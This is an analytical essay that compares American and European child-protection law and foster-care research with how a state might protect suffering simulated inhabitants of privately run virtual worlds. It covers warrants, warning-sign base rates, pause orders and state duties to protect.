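American courts disagree about whether child-protection workers need a warrant to search a home. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and judges normally treat a home search without a warrant as unreasonable unless someone consents or there is an emergency. *Family Policing and the Fourth Amendment* (Ismail, 2023) counts five federal appeals courts that apply this rule to child-protection workers and two that do not, although one of those two has largely avoided the constitutional question. *The Empty Promise of the Fourth Amendment in the Family Regulation System* (Arons, 2023) notes that the Sixth Circuit has also held that social workers need warrants. Pennsylvania's highest court reached the same view in a case where an unidentified source had accused a mother of being homeless and of not feeding one of her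 children during a single eight-hour period (*No "Social Worker Exception" from the Fourth Amendment for Home Searches*, The Volokh Conspiracy).

The courts that don't require warrants rely on a "special needs" exception, which covers searches that serve a purpose beyond ordinary policing, when getting a warrant would be impractical. Weckenman (2021), in *Giving the Green Light*, wants the Supreme Court to adopt this exception for child-abuse investigations, because an abused child depends on a caseworker finding the abuse quickly. The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument in 1989. It observed that police deal with many other serious dangers, and that the Fourth Amendment's requirements don't depend on how serious a judge thinks the danger is.

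In practice, caseworkers seldom ask a judge for permission to enter a home. Ismail reports that agencies describe most home searches as consensual, and that caseworkers requested an order to enter in only about 3 percent of New York investigations. Some of this consent is doubtful. Arons describes a father who told a family court judge that the Fourth Amendment protected him from a search. The judge replied, "When you are winning you need to keep your mouth shut." Molina's *Gould v. The City of New York* (2025) summarises a lawsuit in which families allege that the city's caseworkers get into tens of thousands of homes a year by threatening to call the police or take the children. The families' lawyers, Paul, Weiss, write in *New York Families Win Class Certification in Fourth Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that a federal court's report recommended in early 2026 that the families be allowed to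 sue as a class.

The man keeps his village at home, so the majority rule would protect him too. An official would need his consent or a warrant, and a judge might well find his sister's remark too weak for probable cause. She has never seen the village, and under the New York State Senate's *Power to order investigations* (2014), a judge deciding whether to order entry must consider whether the person who made the report was able to observe what it alleges.

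New York's milder order, which requires parents to bring their child to an interview held without them, would be less reliable for simulated worlds. The man could connect the blacksmith to an inspector by video, and nobody would have to enter the house. But he could also present a copy of the blacksmith saved before the first flood, who would truthfully say there had been no flood, whereas a parent has no earlier copy of a child to present. An agency for simulated worlds would therefore need to examine the machine and its records in many cases where a caseworker could learn enough by talking to the child.

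### What a warning sign is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 private worlds whose inhabitants can suffer, 20 have cruel owners. An agency looks for a warning sign, such as an owner restoring a whole village from the same saved copy several times a week. The sign appears in 80 percent of the worlds with cruel owners and 10 percent of the others, whose owners may only be fixing bugs.

The sign appears in 16 of the 20 cruel worlds. It also appears in 98 of the 980 decent ones, because there are so many more of them. The agency now has a list of 114 worlds, of which only 16, or 14 percent, are cruel.

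Whether 14 percent is enough depends on what step the agency wants to take. Let *p* be the chance that the owner of a listed world is cruel, *B* the good the step does if he is, and *C* the damage it does if he isn't. On average, the step does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. At 14 percent, *B* has to be a little more than six times *C*. A polite visit and an hour with the restoration records could easily meet that condition, since the visit might end years of torture and would take up one afternoon of an innocent owner's time.

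Seizing all 114 worlds could hurt the inhabitants as well as the owners. If each world has four hundred inhabitants, the agency would rescue 6,400 people by taking 39,200 others away from owners who were treating them decently. Some of those others would lose somebody they knew, and all of them would depend on an agency that might run their villages worse. The seizure might seem justified if we counted only the owners' losses, because torture is surely more than six times as bad as losing a computer.

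The agency can also inspect the worlds first, which is better than seizing them all at once. Suppose its visits turn up damning records in 15 of the 16 cruel worlds and, misleadingly, in 5 of the 98 decent ones. Of these 20 worlds, 75 percent are cruel. That would satisfy a preponderance standard, though perhaps not a clear and convincing one. By seizing only these 20, the agency spares 93 decent worlds but misses one more cruel one.

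How often a warning sign is right depends on how common cruelty is. If only 2 owners in 1,000 were cruel, the same warning sign would be right less than 2 percent of the time. Child-protection agencies can estimate such rates from decades of records. Nobody has such records for simulated worlds, so an agency would have to begin with cautious steps and learn from them.

Inquiries also do harm, and an agency that dismissed one as "only an inquiry" would set *C* too low. Ismail describes a mother in South Brooklyn who asked her two children to wait on the pavement while she put on her shoes. She was watching them through the screen door, but a passing driver reported her. Caseworkers arrived that evening while the family was cutting the eight-year-old's birthday cake, examined the children's bodies and searched the kitchen cabinets. Others came the next day and had the children take off their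 shirts and trousers. A caseworker then returned every two weeks for three months.

### Who would notice

Child protection depends heavily on the people who see a child day to day, and it works less well when they stop seeing her.

Sara Sharif was ten when her father and stepmother murdered her in Surrey in August 2023. Her teachers had noticed bruises and alerted the council, and her father had then taken her out of school, saying he would educate her at home. Her death intensified an old argument in England about whether the state should keep track of home-educated children. Most parents who home-educate are not hiding anything, but a parent who is hiding abuse has a reason to keep the child away from teachers.

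The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, will give every council a register of children who are not in school. The UK government promised that the registers would make every child "visible to local authorities", and said that a new duty to share information about children's safety would help prevent cases like Sara's. The Department for Education (2026) told councils in a letter that the measures should help them find children who are at risk of harm or not getting a suitable education. According to Ed Yourself's *Best Interests*, a critical account on a home-education site, councils will be able to keep a child on a school's roll during a child-protection enquiry, or if the child has been on a protection plan in the past five years.

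The rules on children outside school are not yet in force. A consultation on the Department for Education's *Children Not in School statutory guidance* (2026) runs until February 3, 2027, and Parliament must approve detailed regulations before the rules can take effect, according to Ed Yourself's *Guidance Consultation England 2026*. But guidance on the information-sharing duty took effect on September 30, according to Safeguarding Network's *New Information Sharing Duty*.

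Dentel (2026), writing for an American homeschooling organisation in *England's New Homeschool Law Looks All Too Familiar*, sees "a fundamental mistrust of parents" in the law. Ed Yourself complains more specifically that council officers, not courts, will decide what is best for the child, and that an officer will find it risky to let any child leave school. This is a good point about officials in general. The public will blame an inspector who overlooks a tortured simulated village but will rarely hear about a needless visit to a harmless one, so inspectors left to themselves would probably lower the threshold for stepping in.

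A register of simulated worlds would be harder to keep than a register of children. English officials usually know that a child exists because somebody recorded the birth, and they can ask where she is if no school has her. Nobody records the birth of a simulated blacksmith, so a register would list only the owners who chose to comply and would miss the man running a village in his spare room. It would still have some use, since officials who found an unregistered village would already have one offence to investigate.

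The English rule about children under enquiry suggests a narrower measure. Taking a child out of school is usually innocent, but it is more suspicious the week after a social worker has called. Similarly, a customer might move a simulated village from a hosting company to a home computer to save money, or because the company had started asking about the floods. A law could forbid such moves while an enquiry was open. It would also have to require the company to keep a copy, because the customer might already have downloaded the village before the enquiry began.

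Legislators could also create mandated reporters for simulated worlds. Employees of games companies, repair technicians and hosting firms are the obvious candidates. But a teacher can recognise a bruise, while a hosting firm may see only encrypted files and a processor under heavy load. The law would need to list signs that such people could recognise, and each sign would produce false alarms like the 98 in the example. These reporters would also miss any computer that its owner never connected to a network, rented out or sent for repair.

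If no one can see the inhabitants, officials might have to inspect without suspicion. American law allows this for some purposes. Ismail explains that since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a building inspector can get a warrant to check a basement without evidence that its owner has broken the fire code. The inspector only has to show that the building is due for its regular inspection. The owner isn't being accused of anything, because the neighbours' buildings are inspected too.

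Ismail argues that this does not justify child-protection searches, which begin with an accusation against a particular family and may extend to every bedroom and medicine cabinet. Routine checks of simulated worlds could be more like the fire inspector's. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which would examine a machine for crimes and then forget everything else, could have a narrower task than any caseworker. But a personal computer holds its owner's letters, photographs and medical records, which a basement usually does not. It would be reasonable to begin with commercial hosts and registered worlds, and to require a warrant based on specific evidence for a machine in somebody's home, although the man would then probably go undetected until his sister called.

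### When a day lasts almost three years

Suppose the agency takes the sister's call seriously and acts within the 24 hours New York requires. If the man's village runs a thousand times faster than the outside world, about 2.7 years pass for the blacksmith in that time. If the investigator takes the full 60 days to reach a finding, 164 years pass in the village. By then, everyone who lived there when the sister called would be dead, either of old age or because the man ended their lives sooner.

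Even the emergency procedures are too slow for a village that runs a thousand times faster than we do. An officer who drives for an hour to reach the house arrives nearly six weeks later by the village clock. Setting the deadline in the villagers' time would not help much, because a duty to respond within one of their days would give the agency only 86 seconds. If the village instead ran at a thousandth of our speed, a 60-day investigation would last less than an hour and a half for the villagers, and officials could be much more careful.

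Speed also undermines the safeguards for the man. Under the New York State Senate's *Emergency removal without court order*, officials may take a child without a judge's order only if there isn't time to get one. Courts try to keep this exception narrow. Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Father wins constitutional appeal after the city seized his child* (2026) describes a New York City father whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing. Caseworkers objected to the baby's mother, who had neglected earlier children, but they let the father keep his newborn son overnight and told him to bring the baby to their office in the morning. They then took the boy without a court order and kept him from his father for nearly three years. In May 2026, a federal appeals court revived the father's lawsuit because a jury could find that the city had had time to ask a judge.

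In the fast village, that one night would last more than a year, so officials could truthfully say in every case that they had no time to get an order. The emergency exception would then replace the rule. The rule is already under strain. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Parents and Children in NYC File Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) alleges on behalf of families that New York City uses its emergency power in more than half of all removals.

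A simulated world can be paused, a remedy no court can order for a child. A judge who received the sister's report could order the man to pause the village until someone had looked at it. Sixty days in foster care can do a child lasting harm, but the blacksmith would notice nothing if the village were paused for sixty days. The man would lose two months of his hobby. A pause therefore makes *C* in the earlier calculation small without giving the agency control of anybody's life, so weak evidence might justify a pause even where it fell far short of justifying a seizure.

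A pause can cause harm. An emulated engineer with clients outside would lose work, and a blacksmith who talked to a volunteer every evening would wake to find that the volunteer had been grieving or had moved away. A pause that nobody lifted would be hard to distinguish from killing the whole village, so the order should expire automatically unless a court renews it. The man running the simulation also has to receive the order and obey it, and he could simulate another century of floods before the officer arrives.

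Restricting speed in advance would be safer. A legislature could ban running inhabitants at more than, say, ten times our pace unless the machine had a monitor that reacted at their speed. At ten times our pace, a 24-hour response would leave a victim waiting ten days. That is too long for someone caught in a flood, but the same people would still be there when the investigator arrived.

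## Whether the state must protect or merely may

Suppose the sister's call meets the legal threshold for the agency to inspect the village. The official who took the call files a note but does nothing more, and the man floods the village again that weekend. Whether the state has wronged the villagers depends on whether the law required the official to act or only allowed it.

American constitutional law and European human-rights law give nearly opposite answers on whether the state must protect children. Neither helps simulated inhabitants today, because both protect persons and no legal system yet counts them as persons. But a legislature that decided to protect simulated inhabitants would have to choose between the two approaches, each of which is set out in a well-known case.

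### Joshua DeShaney

Joshua DeShaney lived with his father, Randy, in Neenah, Wisconsin. According to Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), officials first heard in January 1982, when Joshua was two, that he might be in danger. Randy's second wife, who was divorcing him, told the police that he had hit the boy and left marks. The county's Department of Social Services interviewed Randy, who denied it, and took no further action.

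A year later, a hospital admitted Joshua with bruises and abrasions. The doctor suspected abuse, and the department immediately got a court order placing Joshua in the hospital's custody. Three days later, a team that included a paediatrician, a psychologist, a detective and the county's lawyer decided there was too little evidence to keep him. The team recommended preschool for Joshua and counselling for Randy, and wanted Randy's girlfriend to move out. Randy promised to cooperate, and the court sent Joshua home.

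Emergency-room staff reported new injuries a month later, but the caseworker saw no basis for action. She visited the home monthly over the next six months and noticed suspicious injuries on Joshua's head, that he was not enrolled in school, and that the girlfriend was still there. She recorded this in her files, along with her suspicion that someone in the household was abusing him, but did nothing more. In November 1983 the emergency room reported him again. On her next two visits, the household told her Joshua was too ill to see her. In March 1984 Randy beat him into a coma. Joshua, who was four, survived with permanent brain damage, and a court convicted Randy of child abuse.

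Joshua and his mother sued the county and its officials for violating the Fourteenth Amendment, whose Due Process Clause forbids a state to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. They lost by six votes to three.

Rehnquist started from the wording of the clause, which limits what a state may do to people but does not guarantee them any level of safety. He thought its framers wanted to protect people from the state, and left the question of how far the state should protect them from each other to ordinary politics. He reasoned that if the Constitution gives nobody a right to protective services, nobody can sue under it over an injury that those services would have prevented.

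Joshua's lawyers also argued that the county had a duty to him in particular, because it knew about the danger and had undertaken to protect him. Rehnquist agreed that a state sometimes owes protection to particular people. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Court had required prisons to provide medical care because prisoners cannot find a doctor themselves. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), it had required states to keep patients reasonably safe when committing them to institutions against their will. Rehnquist held that the duty in these cases arose because the state had restrained someone, and that officials could not create it by knowing about a danger or saying they would help.

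Randy was a private citizen, and Joshua was in his custody when the beatings happened. The county had once held Joshua for three days, but Rehnquist thought that returning him "placed him in no worse position" than if it had never acted. He allowed that the county might still owe Joshua something under Wisconsin's tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), under which people can be liable for carelessly carrying out a rescue they chose to begin. Wisconsin's voters could also create broader liability.

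### What the dissenters thought Wisconsin had done

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. He thought Rehnquist should have started with what Wisconsin had done. State law sent nearly every report of child abuse to the county department. The police passed on reports from Randy's second wife and his neighbours, and hospital staff went to the department three times. All of these people could reasonably feel that they had done their part, and only the department could decide what happened next. Brennan concluded that the programme had "effectively confined" Joshua in a violent home until the department chose to remove him, and that it might even leave children like Joshua worse off than if it did not exist.

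Brennan supported this with a close reading of *Youngberg*. Nicholas Romeo had the mental capacity of an eighteen-month-old and had been unable to look after himself long before the state put him in an institution. Brennan therefore thought the confinement mattered because it separated Romeo from other people who might have helped him, not because it made him helpless. In his view, a state that cuts off private help and then refuses to provide its own is responsible for the result.

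The weak point in Brennan's argument is that he could not show that anyone would have rescued Joshua if the department had not existed. He gave good reasons to think that the programme led people to report abuse and do nothing more. Without it, the neighbours might have done more for the boy, or they might only have complained to the police.

The duty Brennan proposed was fairly modest. A caseworker who made an honest mistake or was merely careless would not have been liable. He wanted Joshua to have the chance to prove that officials had failed him arbitrarily, without exercising any professional judgment.

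Blackmun also wrote a short dissent, remembered for the words "Poor Joshua!" He compared the majority to judges before the Civil War who denied relief to fugitive slaves and said that the law left them no choice. He thought the precedents could be read broadly or narrowly, and that judges should choose the compassionate reading. This is a fair criticism of Rehnquist's claim that the law settled the matter, but it gives a caseworker much less guidance than Brennan's rule.

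### Dangers that officials create

Rehnquist wrote that Wisconsin played no part in creating the dangers Joshua faced and did not make him more vulnerable to them. Many lower courts now hold that a state which does create a danger may have to protect people from it. The idea is older than *DeShaney*. In a 1979 case that Brennan cited, police arrested the guardian of three young children and left the children by a busy highway at night.

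In *Amanda Rakes v. Jonathan Roederer*, a 2024 federal appeal, the victim, Amylyn, may have relied on a false assurance. According to her estate, police told her that the man she lived with would be kept at a hospital. He was not kept there, and he came home and killed her and himself. One officer's estate asked the Supreme Court to decide whether liability for state-created danger is compatible with a clause meant to protect people from the state. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Estate of Te'Juan Johnson v. Rakes*, 2025), which leaves the state-created danger exception in place wherever lower courts accept it.

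Victims seldom find it easy to hold the state liable for failing to protect them. They must show conduct that would "shock the conscience", a standard the Eighth Circuit repeated in *Sonia Melendez v. City of Grand Island* (2026). In March 2026 another federal appeals court rejected a claim arising from a hostage crisis in New Mexico because the police had neither held the victim in custody nor created the danger, according to Robles Rael's *Estate of Cristal Cervantes v. City of Las Vegas, et al*.

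The most important recent decision, the Fifth Circuit's *Sterling v. City of Jackson* (2026), goes further against victims. Residents of Jackson, Mississippi, alleged that their city had caused lead to leach into the tap water and then told them it was safe to drink. In September, a ten-to-five majority dismissed their constitutional claims, relying partly on *DeShaney*. It told them to sue under tort law, elect better officials or petition their legislators. Judge Haynes, dissenting, objected that the majority never mentioned state-created danger, although the residents had argued it throughout and ten other federal appeals courts accept the doctrine.

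The majority's advice would be of little use to the blacksmith, because he cannot vote in any election outside the village. A legislature that wanted officials to have a duty to protect him could not safely rely on judges to find that duty in the Constitution.

### When "shall arrest" does not mean must

A duty written into a statute can fail too. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales had a court order in Colorado restricting her estranged husband's contact with her and their three daughters, aged ten, nine and seven. The notice on the back said that police "shall arrest" anyone they had probable cause to believe had violated such an order. One evening in June, he took the girls from outside the house without arranging it first. By her account, reproduced by FindLaw with the Supreme Court's opinion, she phoned the police five times, told them he was at an amusement park in Denver, and went to the station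 at 12:50 a.m. The officer who took her report then went to dinner. At about 3:20 her husband arrived at the station and opened fire. The police killed him and found the girls' bodies in his truck.

Gonzales argued that her right to have the police enforce the order was a kind of property, and that the town had taken it from her without due process. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that American police have always had discretion, even under laws that seem to command arrests. He added that even if Colorado had made enforcement compulsory, it would not follow that Gonzales was personally entitled to it.

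Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, replied that Colorado had joined a wave of states passing such laws because police kept treating domestic violence as a private matter. He pointed to courts in Oregon and Tennessee that had let victims sue under similar statutes. Stevens is more persuasive about what legislators wanted, but a drafter should plan for courts that read the law as Scalia did. If a law for simulated inhabitants provided only that the agency "shall investigate," the villagers might have no right to an investigation. The law would also have to state that they have that right and name someone who may go to court for them.

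### The European duty

In October 1987 a health visitor in England referred a family to social services, partly because the eldest child, a girl of about five, was stealing food at night. *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes what followed. Neighbours reported screaming and said the children spent most of the day locked out of the house or shut in their bedrooms. Police found mattresses soaked in urine. The girl and one of her brothers ate from the bins at school. Officials and teachers met more than a dozen times about the family, and in January 1991 one of these meetings concluded that there was little evidence to support going to court. The council took the four children into emergency care only in 1992, after their mother said she would batter them if it didn't. A child psychiatrist called it the worst case of neglect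 and emotional abuse she had seen in her career.

The children sued the council for negligence and lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, but won at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and requires states to secure this protection for everyone within their jurisdiction. The Court held that states must therefore protect people from such treatment by private individuals, and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent ill-treatment that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. By the end of the case, the UK government no longer disputed that it had failed to do so. *Z and Others v United Kingdom, ECtHR, 10 May 2001* (Bagshaw, 2001) notes that the Court also found a breach of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy in a national forum.

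Rehnquist said that knowing about a child's danger creates no duty to act, whereas under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, the duty depends mostly on that knowledge. Joshua's lawyers would probably have won in that court with the caseworker's files alone.

Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) also imposes a duty on states, which must take all appropriate legislative, administrative, social and educational measures to protect children from violence, abuse and neglect by parents or anyone else caring for them. The article envisages procedures for reporting and investigating abuse, so a government has to build a system before it knows of any particular case. Almost every country has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it. The convention defines a child as a human being under eighteen, which excludes the fifty-year-old blacksmith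 both because he is simulated and because he is an adult.

### From an unknown village to a seized one

Suppose a legislature gives the villagers the legal status of persons but has not decided what officials owe them. How the two approaches differ depends on how involved the state already is.

While the man keeps his secret, officials know nothing about the village. On Rehnquist's view they owe it nothing. On the Strasbourg view it matters whether they ought to have known, and with a sealed computer and no witnesses, they surely could not have been expected to. But a state could keep itself ignorant by giving the sister nobody to call. Under a rule modelled on Article 19, that would be a failure even if no official had ever heard of a flooded village. The rule would not require the state to search every home computer, because an appropriate measure must also respect the neighbours' privacy.

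Under the American rule, the Constitution allows the agency to file the sister's report and do nothing more. The European rule requires a reasonable step, which for a single second-hand remark might be a visit or an application to pause the village. If the agency asks for a warrant and a judge refuses, it has still met its duty. The agency would also have to act quickly. In *Z and Others*, the Court condemned a delay of four and a half years, which a village running at a thousand times our speed would live through in under two of our days.

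A licensed village is harder to classify, and no reported case deals with licensing a simulated world. Rehnquist asked whether the state had left Joshua worse off than if it had never acted. That test gives a strange result if the man needed a licence to create the villagers, because they would not exist without the state's act, which raises the non-identity problem again. The test works normally if the licence let him take over an existing village from a kind volunteer, because the blacksmith was better off before. A court that accepts state-created danger might then hold the agency responsible if the agency knew what the man was like. Under the Strasbourg rule, a licence mainly affects what officials ought to know. An agency that examined the owner and his plans can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the floods.

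Both approaches impose a duty when the state seizes the hardware, because the agency then controls the power supply, the harvest and the backups, and no one else can provide them. Romeo was helpless before he entered the institution, and the state still owed him safety once it held him there. A government lawyer therefore could not avoid the duty by arguing that the state has not restrained the blacksmith, who was just as confined when the man had the computer. A police officer who takes the machine as evidence in an unrelated fraud case would have four hundred people in her custody, perhaps without knowing it.

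Handing the village to a private hosting firm should not end the state's responsibility. Rehnquist left open whether a state must protect children it has placed in foster homes, but noted that several appeals courts had held that it must. The House of Lords, which had rejected the four siblings' claims, later allowed a negligence claim by a young man who had been in council care from the age of ten months until he was seventeen.

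Under the American rule, the agency takes on an expensive duty if it rescues the villagers and none if it leaves them with the man. An official worried about her budget would therefore have a reason to leave the computer where it is.

### Whether forbidding rescue is restraint

The sister might act herself by going to her brother's house while he is out, copying the village onto her own computer and deleting the original. In most places this would be a crime, because the law protects computers from intruders whatever their motives. By forbidding this rescue, does the state restrain the villagers in a way that obliges it to protect them?

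On Rehnquist's account, a law against burglary does not restrain the blacksmith. His examples of restraint are imprisonment, commitment to an institution and similar losses of personal liberty, and the law imposes none of these. Brennan's account gives more support for a duty to protect, since the law cuts off private help. He cited a 1971 decision striking down court fees that kept poor people from getting divorced. Because only the state can end a marriage, it could not deny them a divorce for being unable to pay.

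But if every law against breaking in counted as restraint, a state would owe protection to anyone behind a locked door. Brennan relied on a programme that took over the job of protecting children, not on the fact that the law also barred Joshua's neighbours from taking him away.

The villagers are still worse off than most people behind locked doors. A child may run to a neighbour or tell a grandmother on the phone, and burglary laws don't forbid that kind of help. Nobody can help the blacksmith without getting into the machine, so a ban on getting in removes all private help. There are good reasons for the ban, since most owners who trigger a warning sign may be innocent and amateur rescuers would be less careful than inspectors. But a state that forbids private rescue should take on the job itself.

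A court could reach that conclusion even on Rehnquist's terms if officials undid a rescue. Suppose the sister succeeds, and the police take the copied village from her and return it to her brother as stolen property. The villagers would have been safe on her computer if the state had not acted, so it has left them worse off by knowingly returning them to the floods. When the county sent Joshua home, by contrast, it undid only its own three days of custody. Blackmun's comparison with the fugitive-slave cases therefore fits the villagers better than it fits Joshua.

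### What a duty would do to the officials

Judges on both sides of the Atlantic have worried about how officials would behave if their victims could sue. MPR News' *The sad end of 'poor Joshua'* (2015) quotes the columnist Ellen Goodman, who thought a ruling for Joshua might have exposed any firefighter, police officer, ambulance driver or social worker to a lawsuit. Rehnquist defended the officials by saying that if they had taken Joshua from his father too early, the father might well have sued them under the same Due Process Clause.

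Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading judgment against the four English siblings, feared that liability would make councils defensive. He thought a council that could be held liable for removing a child without investigating properly would be tempted to wait for firmer facts while the abuse went on. He was predicting behaviour without data, but his example shows that liability can encourage delay as well as haste, depending on which mistake has worse consequences for the official.

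The best argument for a duty is that an agency with only a power to protect simulated inhabitants would probably not use it when money was short. At present, the agency would risk more by acting against the man than by doing nothing. He could sue if it wrongly seized his computer, but the villagers could not sue over a flood. An agency that overlooks a beaten child at least risks a scandal, whereas nobody may ever learn that it overlooked the village.

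A badly designed duty could push officials to seize too many worlds. Damages for the torture of four hundred people would be enormous compared with the price of a computer. Suppose a missed case of cruelty costs the agency ten times as much as a needless seizure. An agency that cared only about its budget would then seize any world where the chance of cruelty was above one in eleven. The 114 suspicious worlds in the earlier example each had a 14 percent chance, so the agency would seize them all, including the 98 whose owners had done nothing wrong.

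The legislature can avoid much of this by holding officials responsible for failing to investigate, but not for every failure to seize. The agency would have to assess each report, take a proportionate step and record its reasons. Brennan's protection for professional judgment would cover an inspector who examined the restoration records and honestly misread them, but not the official who filed the sister's call and did nothing more.

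That protection has a gap, because officials can exercise judgment repeatedly and still do nothing. The English professionals discussed the four siblings for years, and a court using Brennan's standard might well have excused them. The Strasbourg court considered whether the children had been effectively protected. A law could combine the two standards by accepting an honest judgment the first time and requiring an outsider to review the case if reports kept arriving. Joshua's emergency-room visits would have triggered such a review months before the last beating.

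Simulated inhabitants can also be copied, which creates a problem of scale that child protection has never faced. An owner could copy a village of 400 ten thousand times, then stop paying for electricity and leave taxpayers with four million dependants. If the state had to keep every inhabitant running at full speed, one irresponsible owner could bankrupt the agency. A duty to take reasonable steps would cost less because the agency could pause and store the copies while a court looked for money or a new keeper.

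Somebody would also have to enforce the duty. The Official Solicitor, a public officer who acts for people unable to conduct their own cases, sued the council on behalf of the four English children. The villagers would need a similar officer who was independent of the agency and had access to its files, because the official who ignored the sister's call is unlikely to tell the villagers about it.

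## Whether intervention helps those it is meant to protect

Officials who intervene to protect the villagers could leave them worse off, for example by taking the village from the man and giving it to a host that goes bankrupt within a year. Nobody has ever rescued a simulated person, so there is no record of how such interventions turn out. But American officials investigate the welfare of millions of children every year, and economists have found a fairly good way to measure what happens to some of the children they remove from their homes.

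### The size of the system

National figures come from the US Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, an annual report based on state records. The latest edition, published on January 16, 2026, covers the year to September 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), agencies received about 4,365,000 referrals alleging child maltreatment and accepted 47.1 percent of them. They responded to about 2.06 million reports and confirmed abuse or neglect of 532,228 children. According to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, states reported 1,773 deaths, and 170,955 children entered foster care.

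The numbers are much larger over a whole childhood. Based on data from 2003 to 2014, about 37.4 percent of American children go through an investigation before they turn 18. Yi, Edwards and Wildeman estimate in *Cumulative Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment and Foster Care Placement for US Children* that about 11.7 percent have a confirmed case. So roughly two out of three children in these investigations never have a confirmed case. Some of those families, but not all, have done nothing wrong. Maltreatment can go unconfirmed because small children cannot describe what happened to them, and Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which an unconfirmed report predicted later reports almost as well as a confirmed one.

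Changes in total deaths are not a reliable measure of whether the system protects children. Recorded deaths fell by 10 percent in 2024, but Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, point out that Maryland's large drop came from a change of definition. Child Welfare Monitor attributes the whole national decline to five states that had changed or made errors in their counting. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals, notes that deaths fell by 12 percent between 2022 and 2024 while entries into foster care fell by about 6 percent, but says that fewer removals almost certainly did not cause the fall in deaths.

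The long-term trend is more encouraging. Since 1993, confirmed sexual abuse has fallen by 70 percent, physical abuse by 63 percent and neglect by 31 percent, according to Finkelhor and colleagues. Child-protection agencies may deserve some of the credit, since they hired more staff when the decline began. But the economy also improved, prosecutors became more aggressive and doctors had new psychiatric drugs to prescribe. Researchers disagree about which of these mattered.

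An agency for simulated worlds would find its own totals even harder to interpret. New Jersey confirms 1.2 victims per thousand children and Maine confirms 15.4, a difference that surely comes more from rules and definitions than from how parents behave. If the agency announced that cruelty to villagers had halved, a reader would first need to check whether it had changed its definition of cruelty.

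### Borderline cases in Illinois and Michigan

Foster children often do badly in later life. Doyle (2007) notes in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* that nearly a fifth of American prisoners under thirty had spent time in foster care. Officials tend to remove children from the worst homes, and those children might have done badly anywhere, so these outcomes do not show that foster care harmed them.

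Joseph Doyle, an economist at MIT, found a way round this problem in Illinois. Child-protection offices there usually give each new case to the next investigator on a list, so whether a family gets a strict or a lenient investigator is largely chance. Suppose that 30 of every 100 children enter foster care when the investigator is strict, and 20 when the investigator is lenient. The two groups of families are alike on average, so any later difference between the children should come from the ten extra removals. If 20 of every 100 children with a strict investigator end up in juvenile court, and 17 of every 100 with a lenient one, the ten removals have produced three extra court cases, which means that removal raised the risk for those ten children by 30 percentage points.

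This method works only if strict investigators don't get harder cases. Doyle found no sign that they did, after excluding sexual abuse cases, which go to specialists. The method also requires that investigators affect children's later lives only through removal, and that a strict investigator would remove any child whom a lenient one would. Even then, it measures the effect of removal only on children whom some investigators would remove and others wouldn't.

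Doyle studied school-age children from families that had received welfare. Among 15,039 children in the county that includes Chicago, removal from home raised the chance of a juvenile court case by about 35 percentage points, roughly tripling it. Removed girls were about twice as likely to become teenage mothers, and removed children later earned about $1,300 less per quarter. *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle 2008) follows 23,254 children from the rest of Illinois and finds that being removed made children whose cases were close calls two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system in adulthood.

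These estimates are very rough. The juvenile court effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 62 percentage points, and the result on teenage births could be due to chance. The estimated loss in quarterly earnings is larger than the sample's average quarterly earnings of $1,044. Doyle urges caution about the size of the effects and concludes mainly that large benefits from removal were unlikely for these children.

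Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, applied the same method to 242,233 investigations involving Michigan schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016 and found nearly the opposite result. Foster care cut a borderline child's chance of a later abuse or neglect report from 25.5 percent to 12.3 percent. These children also attended about ten more days of school a year. Their maths scores rose by roughly the equivalent of a move from the 33rd percentile to the 46th, although that estimate is less certain.

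Surprisingly, in the first year, when most of the children were still in foster care, they did no better than similar children who had stayed at home. The gains came several years later, after 85 percent of the borderline children had gone back to their birth parents. To get their children back, parents had to satisfy a court that the home was safe, and many received drug treatment, counselling or parenting classes. Adults who had mistreated a child were also less likely to mistreat any child in later years if the first one had gone into care. Gross and Baron therefore think the parents improved, which is the most natural reading of the evidence.

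Later work also complicates the Illinois result. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that removal in Michigan substantially reduced borderline children's chances of arrest, conviction and imprisonment as adults. AEI's *Wards of the State Review* puts the fall in convictions at 28 percentage points, which is large enough to warrant the caution Doyle urged about results pointing the other way. *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2022) found that, among Rhode Island children investigated before the age of six, removal raised girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a grade, but had no detectable effect on boys. Gross and Baron cite a 2014 study by Warburton and others in which foster care harmed boys aged 16 to 18.

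The results from Illinois and Michigan probably differ because the states' foster care differed. The typical stay in Illinois lasted over two years longer, and 45 percent of foster children there lived in three or more homes, compared with 31 percent in Michigan. By the time of the Michigan study, agencies across the country were also placing more children with relatives. Gross and Baron found little evidence that the borderline children themselves had been different. With only two states and two periods to compare, nobody can be sure of the explanation, but a short stay in one home could plausibly do a child more good than years of moving around.

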